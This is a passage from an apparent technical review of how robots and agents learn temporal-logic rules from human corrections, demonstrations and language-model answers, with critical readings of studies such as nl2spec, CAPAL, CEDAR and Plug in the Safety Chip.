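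Wang also tested the learner on participants whose corrections it had never seen, and most versions showed no significant loss of accuracy. If people's timing is similar enough, researchers can measure in one group how likely a stop is under each rule, then use those probabilities to interpret stops by new people. So far the evidence covers only where people want a block to go, and does not yet show that the same approach can identify which formula they have in mind.

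### How real teachers compare with the assumed ones

These studies assume that teachers never mislabel a run, and none reports how often people do. If each of the 27 people in the table-setting study had an independent 5% chance of getting each of the three verdicts wrong, about four would have made at least one mistake. Eleven participants ended with a wrong formula ranked first, and the published results don't show whether wrong verdicts, unlucky demonstrations or too few questions were responsible. The researchers knew the correct formula for each task, so they could have checked the verdicts against it.

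The number of questions looks manageable. Shah and colleagues asked for three verdicts, and Roy and Huang's learner needed 12 to 16 labels on average. Wang and colleagues' participants watched 64 attempts in an hour, but they were paid and had nothing else to do. People who are busy with something else, such as cooking dinner, may not answer 16 questions.

The least realistic teacher is the one in Camacho and McIlraith's loop, who has to read a formula and produce a counterexample. People struggled to illustrate even an operation that someone had just described to them in a sentence. They come closest to what the theory assumes when they judge a finished run that the learner has chosen. Interruptions fall in between, because people give them readily but a learner has to allow for the delay and can't assume that silence means approval.

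In all the studies with people, the researchers decided what was correct and told the participants, using a picture of the table, a coloured hole or a sentence about lists. This makes the participants easier to learn from than a household, because they could not change their minds about the rule, disagree with another teacher or discover halfway through that it depended on whether guests were coming. These causes of conflicting labels are the hardest for a learner to tell apart, and testing for them would require letting people teach their own rules over several days.

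## Trials of corrections given in words

People struggle to invent good examples, but they can usually say what a robot did wrong. In the earlier count, one sentence ruled out far more candidate specifications than one label did, but the count assumed that the program interpreted the sentence perfectly. A real program has to work out what the person meant before it can revise the specification.

### From a sentence to a changed formula

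Suppose the robot's current formula is F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork, and it has just carried out r1, placing the bowl and then the plate. The person says, "No, the plate goes first." A program can then derive a new formula in four steps.

1. Decide what the sentence denies. A correction has to be false of the thing it corrects. "The plate goes first" is false of r1 because of the order, so the person isn't objecting to the bowl as such. Neither clause of the hypothesis is wrong. The formula lacks a clause.
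2. Ground the words, which means connecting them to things the robot can observe. "Plate" becomes the proposition Plate. If there are two plates, as in Shah and colleagues' study, the program also has to work out which one. "First" matches no proposition. It describes an order, so it has to become a temporal operator.
3. Turn the result into a constraint. The person hasn't said what the plate comes before, or whether there must be a plate at all, so several constraints are possible.
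4. Merge the constraint with the old formula. The simplest way is to join them with "and". If the old formula had required the bowl before the plate, the two would contradict each other, and the program would have to drop the old clause.

These are four readings for step 3. Plate R ¬Bowl is the weaker version of the until clause because it also holds when there is no plate, as long as there is no bowl either.

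| Reading of "the plate goes first" | Constraint | Executions accepted, of 16 | Accepted together with F Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the bowl, and there must be a plate | ¬Bowl U Plate | 7 | 4 |
| before the bowl, if there is a bowl | Plate R ¬Bowl | 9 | 4 |
| before everything else | (¬Bowl ∧ ¬Fork) U Plate | 5 | 3 |
| at the very next step | X Plate | 5 | 3 |

All four readings are false on r1 and true on the demonstration d1, so neither trace helps to choose between them. Each reading, joined with the whole old formula, accepts only d1, so the robot behaves the same way whichever one the program picks. The person won't notice a wrong choice until something else changes. If the person later allows forks, for example, some readings accept the sequence fork, plate, bowl and others reject it.

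The person may also mean the correction only for this occasion, perhaps because the bowl is hot tonight and has to stand on the plate. Steps 1 and 2 stay the same, but the constraint now applies only to the rest of this run: lift the bowl off, put the plate down, put the bowl back. In step 4 the program adds the constraint to tonight's plan, discards it afterwards and leaves the stored formula unchanged. It must also not store r1 as a rejected trace, because that label alone would eliminate every clause set without the until clause.

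If the program forgets a lasting rule, the person will complain again, but if it stores a temporary request as a lasting rule, the formula becomes too strict, and people tend not to notice.

### Learning the words and the rule together

The first two steps are hard if the learner doesn't know the words. Appelgren and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, built an agent that stacks ten blocks into a tower without being told the rules for stacking them. When it breaks a rule, a simulated teacher says something like "No, put red blocks on blue blocks". The agent knows that the rules relate pairs of colours, but it has no colour words or categories, only the numerical colour value of each block.

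The rules are written in first-order logic, which can make statements about "every block" or "some block", rather than in temporal logic, and they go to a planning program. They describe the finished tower, which also shows the order of building, since a block always goes on after the one beneath it. The teacher's timing also applies to temporal rules. The teacher speaks up as soon as no way of adding the remaining blocks could satisfy the rules, which is when the run first becomes a bad prefix.

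The sentence could mean that every red block must sit on a blue one, or that every blue block must have a red one on top. In speech, stress on "red" or "blue" would show which, but typed text has no stress. The agent can tell which is meant from its own last move. If it has just put a red block on a yellow one and the teacher points at the tower, only the first rule is broken, so the teacher must mean that one. If it has put a yellow block on a blue one, the teacher must mean the second.

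The teacher may also point at a block still on the table to show that it can no longer be placed correctly. If the agent has put a yellow block on a blue one and the teacher points at a leftover red block, the agent should infer that red blocks must sit on blue ones and that its move covered the blue block the red one needed.

The agent knows neither the colours nor the rule, so it calculates how probable each combination of colours and rule is, given that the correction must make sense. It then stores "this block is red" as an example weighted by its probability, and adopts the most likely combination of the two rules, dropping any rule it held before if the evidence now counts against it.

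Appelgren and Lascarides compared this agent with two others on 50 towers for each of four sets of rules, counting the actions the teacher corrected. One baseline acted at random and only avoided repeating a corrected move. The other used the "no" and the pointing but ignored the words. When the teacher pointed at the tower, it could learn only that blocks coloured like the top one in the corrected move mustn't go on blocks coloured like the one beneath. When the teacher pointed at a block on the table, it could form the same kind of rule as the teacher's, but only about colours like those of the blocks involved. The language agent made the fewest mistakes on every set and was close to perfect by the end on most of them. The agent that ignored words came close to perfect only when there was a single rule, and by then it had 25 rules about unnamed colours, whereas the language agent had learned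 the actual rule.

The language agent's advantage depended on reusing words. It did much better than the wordless agent when three rules all mentioned red, but only somewhat better when three rules covered six different colours, because it spent most of its corrections learning the colours. The teacher also makes the task easier, because it is always truthful, it never hesitates, and the agent knows exactly when it will speak. The people in Wang and colleagues' study often stepped in late, and after a late "no" the top two blocks may not be the ones at fault.

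### Corrections that leave out the reason

People often give only partial corrections, such as "no, gently". The 2023 study by Appelgren and Lascarides deals with these, again using rules without temporal operators. Its agent spreads the evidence over every rule that could explain the correction. The study also shows how much a learner can infer by assuming that the teacher is making sense.

Their example is wiping a table, where almonds need a slow, gentle wipe and marker ink a quick, firm one. Suppose the robot has just wiped up almonds too hard. "No, wipe marker firmly" would make no sense as a correction. "No, wipe almonds gently" makes sense only if there were almonds on the table and the wipe wasn't gentle. Even a robot that knew neither "almonds" nor "gently" can therefore gain an example of what almonds look like and an example of a wipe that isn't gentle. It can also gain an example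 of a gentle wipe from a later "yes", once it is confident that a rule required one.

The experiments replaced wiping with coloured shapes and a choice of speed, energy and direction. Each experiment ran for five trials of 100 situations with a simulated teacher. In one experiment the teacher always stated the full rule, and in the other it stated half the rules only partially.

| Agent | Mean mistakes, full corrections | Mean mistakes, half of the rules partial |
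|---|---|---|
| acts at random | 16 | 31 |
| hears only "yes" and "no" | 10 | 16 |
| doesn't learn what an adverb excludes | 10 | 22 |
| ignores "yes" | 7 | 13 |
| full agent | 5 | 11 |

The full agent made about twice as many mistakes in the experiment with partial corrections. The random agent, which ignores the teacher, also made about twice as many, so the second set of problems must have been harder. In each experiment, the full agent made about a third as many mistakes as the random agent. Leaving out the reason therefore seems to have made little difference, although five trials and large spreads make the comparison rough. The teacher also mentioned every colour in some full correction. Otherwise the agent would have had no category for that colour and could not have learned a rule about it.

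### Sentences as costs and sub-goals

Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, used sentences to change a robot arm's plan without any formula. The arm chooses its motion by minimising a cost, a number attached to each position and speed. They trained a neural network to turn an image and a sentence into an additional cost.

The network also determines how long a correction applies. "Go slower" or "stay away from the bottle" becomes a constraint, which the planner keeps. "Go to the left of the bottle" becomes a sub-goal, which replaces the original goal until the arm gets there. Sharma and colleagues call the constraints permanent, though their algorithm starts each task with an empty list of constraints.

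In simulation, the planner got stuck on 6.4% of the problems. On those, one sentence raised the success rate from 0% to 81%, and a second raised it to 93%. The planner already had the exact position it had to reach and only needed a way around an obstacle, so these figures don't measure how well sentences repair a wrong goal. When the goal came only from a sentence, the arm reached it in 65% of all problems.

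Success also varied with the kind of sentence. On problems that the planner could solve, speed instructions always worked, "stay away" worked 95% of the time, "left of" 45%, and "behind" 20%. An added cost also constrains the planner less than a clause in a formula does, because the planner can accept a high cost at one moment in exchange for lower costs at others.

### Editing a translation piece by piece

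Language models can write temporal logic directly, so the problem becomes finding their mistakes. In *nl2spec*, by Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), the model lists its sub-translations, each of which pairs a phrase with the part of the formula it became. The user edits, adds or deletes pairs, and the model translates the whole sentence again using the revised pairs.

For example, the model turned "whenever a holds, b holds as well" into G(a ∧ b), which means that a and b are always true. Changing the translation of "b holds as well" to "→ b" fixed the error. For a bowl and a plate, the mistaken formula would be G(Bowl ∧ Plate), which is false on d1 because the table starts empty. A learner that also had a demonstration could therefore catch this error without a person's help.

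Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be hard to translate, along with the formulas they meant. The model translated 16 correctly on its first attempt and 31 after at most three rounds of edits. The researchers made the edits themselves, and they knew both the logic and the intended formulas, so the result doesn't show that someone without that knowledge could do the same.

Cosler and colleagues counted at least nine of the 36 sentences as ambiguous. For one of them, "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", the model's formula required b exactly two steps later. The expert meant that b must hold now or at the next step, which other readers might not have guessed either. The model never correctly translated "Once a happened, b won't happen again", which the expert took to mean that b must not hold from the step after a onwards.

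### Checking a translation against traces

In *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024) combine demonstrations with a written explanation. A language model reads both and proposes several formulas. Their tool, Janaka, scores each formula by how well it fits the demonstrations. If none scores high enough, Janaka takes the best one, replaces random parts with blanks and has a constraint solver fill them so that the fit improves.

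In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a web designer explains that users who log in stay logged in until they log out or their session expires. With p for logging in, q for continued use, r for expiry and s for logging out, ChatGPT proposed F(p → X(q U (r ∨ s))). Gupta and colleagues say that the logs don't match this formula, but they do. The formula excludes almost nothing, because it is true of any log with a step at which nobody logs in, and these logs contain such steps.

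Janaka changed it to G(p → G(q ∨ (r ∨ s))), which fits better but drops the "until". After a login, every later step must show continued use, an expiry or a logout. If s marks only the moment of logging out, a user who logs out and then closes the app breaks this rule, although the designer's explanation allows it. Janaka produced better formulas than the language model alone in 12 of 17 case studies.

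Demonstrations can also fail to reveal an error in the order of events. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh, 2022) presents DialogueSTL, a program that translates commands such as "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube" into temporal logic formulas. DialogueSTL asks the user whether the lamp has to come first. After a "yes", it keeps 3 of 9 candidate formulas and ends with F(lamp on ∧ F(cube in hand)), plus time limits. But a robot can satisfy this formula by picking up the cube in the dark and then turning on the lamp while still holding it.

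The same translation turns "plate, then bowl" into F(Plate ∧ F Bowl), which accepts r1 because the plate and the bowl are both down at the last step. DialogueSTL borrows LTLTalk's assumption that every shorter beginning of a demonstration is unacceptable, but this doesn't rule out the formula, which is true on d1 and false on both of d1's shorter beginnings. Only a trace with the wrong order exposes the mistake, and a person who corrects a robot supplies one.

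### Reading the formula back

If the user can't read logic, the program can translate the formula back into ordinary language. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) does this for signal temporal logic. One language model writes a formula, and a second component, given only that formula, restates it in words. The user either accepts the restatement or says what is wrong with it, in which case the first model tries again, for up to ten rounds.

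One requirement was that a projector blind remain closed for the next five minutes. The first formula was F[0,300] (blind closed), and its restatement was that the blind is closed at some point in the next 300 seconds. The model replaced F with G after being told that the blind must stay closed throughout.

Ye and Yin tested seven translators on 500 requirements that experts had written for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. A panel of language models took the place of the user. They then repeated the test with people and 40 requirements per translator, 280 sessions in all. They don't state the number of participants. These are five of the translators, with the number of parameters in billions (B) where the name includes it:

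| Translator | First formula right | Accepted, simulated user | Accepted, participants | Corrections per session, participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 50.0% | 4.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 62.5% | 3.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 0.35 |

The first column counts correct formulas, and the others count accepted ones. The difference is small for the simulated user, since experts found 629 of the 634 accepted formulas they checked to be correct. Experts did not check the formulas that participants accepted, so the study shows that people quickly reach agreement with a strong translator, but not how often they accept an incorrect formula.

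In another test, Ye and Yin made the judge wrongly accept formulas at a rate of 10%, as a person who skims the restatement might. With the 7B translator, 92.0% of sessions ended in acceptance, but the share of correct formulas fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. As with the wrong hints in Roy and Huang's experiments, the process finished sooner but gave a worse result.

Another comparison measured how much the words of a correction help. The program told the translator only that its formula was wrong and that it should try again, which is no more information than a rejected trace label gives. The 7B model reached 50.0% with this bare rejection and 76.0% with a specific correction. The strongest model reached 89.9% and 99.5%, respectively. These figures come from a separate subset, but the results for bare rejection are close to those for a single attempt.

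The restatement can be wrong. In one session the translator's formula was correct from the first round, but the restatement gave "greater than" as "not equal to" ten times in a row. The simulated user kept correcting a mistake that the formula did not contain, and the session failed.

Each round also produces a whole new formula, and Ye and Yin acknowledge that this can damage parts that were already right. This seems to have happened in one of their successful examples. The requirement was that whenever the driver presses the hazard switch or the car places an automatic emergency call, the hazard lights must start flashing within half a second. The first candidates began with G, "at all times". The formula that the simulated user accepted in round seven, as printed, has no G, so it applies only to a switch pressed or a call placed at the first moment. A program that edited the old formula,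 as ATLAS does, would have been more likely to keep the G.

### "Never" or "not now"

Scope causes mistakes even when the requirement is a complete sentence. Another of Ye and Yin's requirements was that the parking planner must become active within two seconds any time a vehicle reaches the parking zone. The 3B model first attached the two seconds to the wrong operator, which produced a rule about the first two seconds of the drive. It corrected this in two rounds, but with a requirement of the same form about route guidance, it repeated the error through all ten rounds.

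Short corrections leave more open. Suppose the robot is lowering the bowl onto an empty table and the person says, "Not the bowl!"

- It could mean never. The constraint G ¬Bowl contradicts F Bowl, and a program that gives the newest input priority would delete the goal of having a bowl at all. The demonstration argues against this reading, since d1 ends with a bowl on the table.
- It could mean not at this step, X ¬Bowl. The robot may then wait a moment and put the bowl down anyway.
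- It could mean not until something else has happened, and the person hasn't said what. If it is the plate, the constraint is ¬Bowl U Plate.

The demonstration fits the last two readings equally well. The robot can test the second by pausing and reaching for the bowl again, but this would annoy the person.

A formula is evaluated on one execution at a time, so it can't specify whether a rule still applies after tonight. Unless the trace records a condition such as Guests, no operator can express "tonight only", and the rule lasts as long as the program stores it. The trials fix in advance how long rules last. Appelgren and Lascarides' teacher only ever states lasting rules, and the users of nl2spec and of Ye and Yin's system are writing specifications. Sharma and colleagues' network determines how long a correction lasts from the type of sentence, so "stay away from the table" remains in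 force for the rest of the task even if the person meant only until the varnish dries.

Reading the formula back doesn't help either, because the restatement contains only what is in the formula. The program would have to add the scope itself, for example by saying "From now on I'll put the plate down before the bowl," so that the person can answer, "No, just tonight."

### Words without a proposition

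If the person says, "No, the napkin goes first", and the robot has no proposition for napkins, the second step fails. DialogueSTL matches each phrase to one of 15 known propositions and asks the user to rephrase when its confidence is low. Rephrasing helps only if the robot knows the object by another name. If DialogueSTL has high confidence in a wrong match, it may treat the napkin as a plate without asking the user.

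Sharma and colleagues' results show the same difference. Their robot succeeded in 17 of 20 trials with new wording but with only 4 of 10 new objects. It succeeded with a cup, a plate, a fork and a ketchup bottle, and failed with objects including a banana, a candle and a book.

Appelgren and Lascarides' agents instead create a new category when they hear a new word and fill it with examples from the corrections. Some corrections, such as "wipe almonds gently", identify the object outright, while others only narrow the possibilities. If the teacher points at the tower and says "put red blocks on blue blocks", either the upper block is red or the lower one is blue, but not both. Learning the words was the main limit on speed in the 2019 study, even with plain colours. Appelgren and Lascarides expect real objects to be harder, because current vision models need thousands of examples, and they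 suggest adapting pretrained ones.

A language model can also invent a proposition. It can write ¬Bowl U Napkin, restate it correctly and get the person's approval, although nothing in the robot detects napkins. Ye and Yin point out this gap with the phrase "a blue ball", which doesn't by itself specify which sensor a robot should use or what counts as blue. If Napkin is false at every step because no camera detects napkins, the new formula rejects every execution, including the one the person wants, so the robot finds no acceptable way to set the table.

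## Trials with agents that act on the revised specification

A corrected formula matters only when the robot acts on it, and a robot can store the right formula and still violate it partway through a task.

### Adding a formula to a demonstrated motion

*Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2020) describes an early trial that added temporal formulas to movements a robot had learned from a person. The person steers the robot through a task, and a neural network learns to reproduce the movement. The person then writes a formula, and the network trains to minimize the sum of the movement's distance from the demonstration and the amount by which it violates the formula. For "always", this violation is roughly the largest at any step, and for "eventually" it is the smallest.

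In one task, the researchers used a PR-2, a two-armed research robot, to pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container. In their demonstrations they often tipped the cup too early, so they added the rule "Don't tip the cup until you are close to the container". Violation of this rule fell from 0.083 to 0.004, while the distance from the demonstration rose from 0.003 to 0.029. The robot complied partly by moving the cup to the container sooner, because the rule applies only while the cup is far away.

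In another task, the robot reached for a red cube, and the researchers later added two rules that the demonstration had not followed, to avoid a purple bowl and to visit a green cube. Joining each new formula to the old ones with "and" lets researchers keep adding rules to a single demonstration.

However, the formula only adds a penalty, so like the costs in Sharma and colleagues' planner, it doesn't rule anything out. In a simulated test with a speed limit, the violation fell only from 0.0098 to 0.0090. The published penalty for "until" is also zero if the left-hand side holds throughout and the right-hand side never becomes true. A robot trained on ¬Bowl U Plate could therefore leave the table empty without penalty, even though that run violates the formula.

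### Learning a constraint from counterexamples

*CEDAR*, published in August 2026, learns the rule from an instruction and from counterexamples, so nobody has to write a formula. It then blocks behaviour that breaks the rule instead of penalising it. Its agent plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things from them. Given an instruction such as "collect diamonds but sleep at night", the system works as follows:

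1. It chooses an alphabet, the set of symbols that traces may contain. The full list has 1,429 symbols: 16 actions, 1,404 objects and 9 events such as nightfall. A search program retrieves those that seem relevant, and a language model removes the rest.
2. An automaton learner constructs traces and asks a language model whether each one agrees with the instruction. These are Angluin's membership queries.
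3. The learner builds an automaton from the answers, and the system tests it. For a skill such as mining diamonds, the agent acts on the automaton and checks the outcome in the game. For an ambiguous constraint, a person can supply counterexamples.
4. The learner adds each counterexample to its evidence and rebuilds the automaton.
5. The system intersects the constraint's automaton with the skill's, and the agent acts on the result.

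A person supplied counterexamples for three constraints because the game can show whether the agent has a diamond, but not whether working past dusk goes against the person's wishes. The system accepts counterexamples as marks on a recorded run, as demonstrations, or as traces written directly in the alphabet.

| Constraint | Human counterexamples | States in the final automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep at night | 8 | 9 |
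| Mine minerals only at night | 5 | 5 |
| Stay in the windswept forest | 4 | 2 |

Another table in the same paper gives the mining automaton 3 states. The forest rule needs only two states, one for "inside so far" and one for "has left". The simplest version of the sleep rule would need about three, for day, night and failure. The automaton learned for the sleep rule has nine, so it makes further distinctions. These may be useful, such as whether the agent has put its bed down, or they may be mistakes.

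One of the authors, who knew the alphabet and the method, supplied all 17 counterexamples. The counts therefore don't show how many counterexamples an ordinary user would need, or whether an ordinary user could produce them.

### When the language model answers wrongly

The language model answers most of the questions, and some of its answers are wrong. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) introduced the learner CAPAL in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* to handle these errors, and later built it into their Minecraft agent.

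Repeating a question removes accidental errors but not systematic ones. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini 30 times whether each of a set of binary numbers was divisible by three, and for several numbers it was wrong more than half the time. For those numbers, a majority vote would have made the learner more confident in the wrong answer, so CAPAL asks each question once and keeps the answer.

CAPAL instead changes how the learner recognises states. Angluin's algorithm, as described earlier, puts two beginnings of a trace in the same state if they get identical answers for every ending. One wrong answer is then enough to create a false state. CAPAL compares the two beginnings over many endings and measures how often their answers differ. If each answer has probability η of being wrong, two equivalent beginnings still differ whenever exactly one of the two answers is wrong, which happens with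 probability

p₀ = 2η(1 − η)

For η = 0.1, this is 18% of endings. CAPAL puts the beginnings in the same state if they differ on at most a share p₀ + τ of the endings, where τ allows for chance:

τ = min(τ_max, √(ln(2/α) / 2m))

Here m is the number of endings, τ_max is a fixed cap, and α limits the probability of separating two equivalent beginnings.

The test can also miss a real difference. If two beginnings truly differ on a share d of the endings, the expected disagreement for η = 0.1 is 0.18 + 0.64d. Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 in an example run, so CAPAL would tend to merge beginnings that differ on fewer than about 19% of endings. A rule that matters only in a rare situation can produce such a pair, and the learner then needs a counterexample to tell them apart.

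In the same example run, a counterexample corrects the model. The rule is that a string of a's and b's must contain an even number of a's, but the model wrongly accepts "a". The comparison over many endings still finds two states, "even" and "odd", with the right transitions between them, but the wrong answer for "a" makes both states accepting. When the teacher returns "a" as a counterexample, its label overrides the stored answer, and the "odd" state becomes rejecting.

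CAPAL therefore treats contradictions differently depending on their source:

- If a counterexample contradicts the model's answer, the counterexample wins.
- If two counterexamples with opposite labels lead to the same state, the learner assumes that it has merged two different states and looks for an ending that separates them.
- If the same trace returns with the opposite label, the later label replaces the earlier one. A person who rejects r1 on Monday and gives it back as an accepted counterexample on Thursday has, for this learner, accepted it. This is the policy of giving the newest label priority.

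Chen and colleagues tested the learner with several ways of getting answers from GPT-4o. LearnAnyway is an older algorithm that also lets counterexamples override wrong answers.

| How the model answers | Wrong answers | Angluin's algorithm | LearnAnyway | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| directly | 15.6% | 7% | 11% | 25% |
| after reasoning | 6.8% | 39% | 50% | 57% |
| after reasoning and a second check | 4.4% | 43% | 71% | 68% |
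| after reasoning, with contrasting examples | 4.7% | 54% | 71% | 82% |
| through a program it writes once | 1.3% | 68% | 79% | 93% |

The last three columns give the share of automata that each learner found exactly. The paper describes 200 target automata, but every printed share is a multiple of 1/28, so this comparison probably covers only 28. If so, CAPAL found 26 automata in the last row and LearnAnyway found 22. The quality of the answers mattered more than the choice between these two learners.

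The researchers prove that CAPAL will very probably find the right automaton if fewer than half of the answers are wrong. But when 15.6% of the answers were wrong, it found only a quarter of the automata. One likely reason is that the proof assumes random errors, while a language model's errors follow patterns. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) similarly reports that Angluin's algorithm copes well with random noise but poorly with structured noise.

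The proof also assumes a teacher who returns a correct counterexample whenever one exists. Chen and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting a simulated teacher overlook counterexamples up to 10% of the time. Accuracy mostly stayed between 80% and 95%, and consulting the teacher up to four times brought it close to 100%. Repeated consultation works because the simulated teacher's oversights are independent, so it would not help with a person who has misunderstood the instruction and will approve the same wrong automaton all four times.

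### Obeying the constraint throughout the task

Intersecting two automata gives an automaton whose states are pairs, one from each. For the dining table, suppose the skill automaton for "put the bowl on the table" has two states, "no bowl" and "bowl", and the constraint is the three-state automaton for ¬Bowl U Plate. The robot starts in the pair (no bowl, waiting). Placing the bowl leads to (bowl, failed), from which it can't reach a final pair. Placing the plate leads to (no bowl, done), and then placing the bowl leads to (bowl, done), which is final. The agent follows the shortest path to a final pair, so it places the plate first.

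Each pair of skill and constraint states records where the run stands under the rule, so the agent can't forget the rule partway through. If a correction changes the rule, the program replaces the constraint's automaton and intersects again, without relearning the skill or consulting the language model. In the diamonds and sleep example, a skill with 7 states and a constraint with 9 could give 63 pairs, of which the agent can reach 17.

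In the main trial of *CEDAR*, the agent started with a bed and had to craft a diamond pickaxe, keep collecting diamonds and sleep at night. The researchers compared the agent with Voyager and CodeAct, which act through programs written by a language model. They also tested a version of each with an added check that the agent sleeps when night falls. Each condition had five runs, and a run counted as obeying the constraint if it passed expert-written checks.

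| Agent | Found a diamond | Obeyed the constraint | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Voyager with checks | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| CodeAct | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeAct with checks | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| *CEDAR* | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The checks run only when a program returns control, so they helped the code-writing agents less than one might expect. A program that starts mining in the afternoon can continue into the night before any check runs.

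The zero in the row for Voyager with checks can't be right if four of five runs found a diamond and two of five obeyed the constraint, because at least one run must have done both. Even with that run counted, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 21 if the two methods were equally good. With five runs per condition, though, the success rates remain very uncertain. For five successes in five runs, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 48%.

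The agents may also have had different information. According to the paper, no human counterexamples went into the comparisons with code-writing agents. But the sleep automaton in this trial has nine states, as does the one the author taught with eight counterexamples. If they are the same automaton, one agent had eight corrections while the others had only the instruction and, at most, a check. In that case, the trial shows that a learned constraint can hold throughout a task, but not that automata would outperform code if both received the same corrections.

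The evidence for the other two constraints is weaker. In the test of mining only at night, the agent collected an average of 387 objects in one game day, compared with Voyager's 229. However, the results table omits the share of mineral mining done outside the night, which was the announced measure of obedience. In the forest test, maps of the agents' movements show Voyager crossing into other regions and the agent with the learned constraint staying in the forest.

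### A wrong automaton, faithfully obeyed

The guarantee covers the two learned automata, not the person's intention. Errors can occur at several points in the process.

The alphabet may lack a symbol that the rule needs, such as "has three cobblestones". If the symbol exists but the language model left it out, a failed run may expose the omission. The learner then restarts with a larger alphabet, reusing the labels that still apply. If the game accepts the outcome anyway, the run does not reveal the omission.

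Testing can also miss faults. The researchers deliberately damaged correct skill automata and ran them in the game. The runs exposed 94% of the faults on average, but only 49% for emerald ore. The game can check the outcome of a skill, whereas testing a constraint depends on how closely a person pays attention.

Finally, a counterexample may be wrong. CAPAL gives counterexamples priority over everything else, so a wrong one can make it build an automaton for a rule that nobody intended. The researchers acknowledge this and did not test incorrect or conflicting feedback. They had a single annotator, so they also couldn't measure disagreement, although people could interpret "sleep at night" differently. One person might accept an agent that finishes crafting a pickaxe just after dusk, and another might reject it. If both supplied counterexamples, the learner would treat them as coming from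 one person.

### When constraints pile up

Correcting a formula that is too permissive adds requirements, and each one leaves the planner fewer ways to do the task. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Plug in the Safety Chip* with a planner based on GPT-4. A language model translates each constraint into a temporal formula, and an expert checks it. The program then joins all the formulas with "and" and turns them into one automaton.

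The planner proposes one action at a time. The program uses the automaton to block any action that would complete a bad prefix, then gives the planner an explanation and asks for another action.

In one example, a robot had to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten constraints. The task takes 5 actions without constraints, but the plan had 17 after the program blocked four proposals. The program blocked the last one, in which the planner declared the task finished, because the robot had passed through the hallway and had not yet visited the statue. One rule required anyone who had been in the hallway to visit the statue later.

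Yang and colleagues also ran two tasks on Spot, a four-legged robot, with up to ten constraints. A planner that had the constraints only in its prompt obeyed them in 75% of runs with fewer than five constraints and in none with more than five. With the automaton blocking actions, the robot obeyed them in every run and completed the task in 98%. Current language models may keep track of more constraints than GPT-4 did, but prompting alone would still not guarantee compliance.

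When a formula is wrong, blocking can forbid actions the person wants or allow ones they don't. In simulated homes with rules about the order of visiting rooms, the planner completed 98% of its tasks and always obeyed the rules when experts had checked the formulas. Without the expert check, it completed 76% and obeyed the rules in 84% of cases. One of the sample translations in the program's own prompt gets the order backwards, turning "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" into a formula that forbids picking up A before reaching B.

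In three further tests, the constraints contradicted the task. The planner with constraints only in its prompt and another that wrote code both violated them. The planner with the automaton stopped without entering any forbidden state.

After a correction, such a stop suggests that the program may have misinterpreted the person. For example, if the program has stored "Not the bowl!" as G ¬Bowl while the task still requires F Bowl, no final state is reachable from the start. The robot can then ask, before it touches anything, whether the person meant "never" or "not yet".

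An automaton reveals only contradictions within the formulas. Suppose a plate must follow whenever the bowl is on the table, but the plates are in a locked cupboard. The automaton still has a path to a final state after the robot places the bowl, because the formula doesn't mention the lock. The program lets the robot place the bowl, and only then does the robot discover that it can't finish. The agent in *CEDAR* disables a transition that fails in the game and looks for another path, but here there is none, and the bowl is already on the table.
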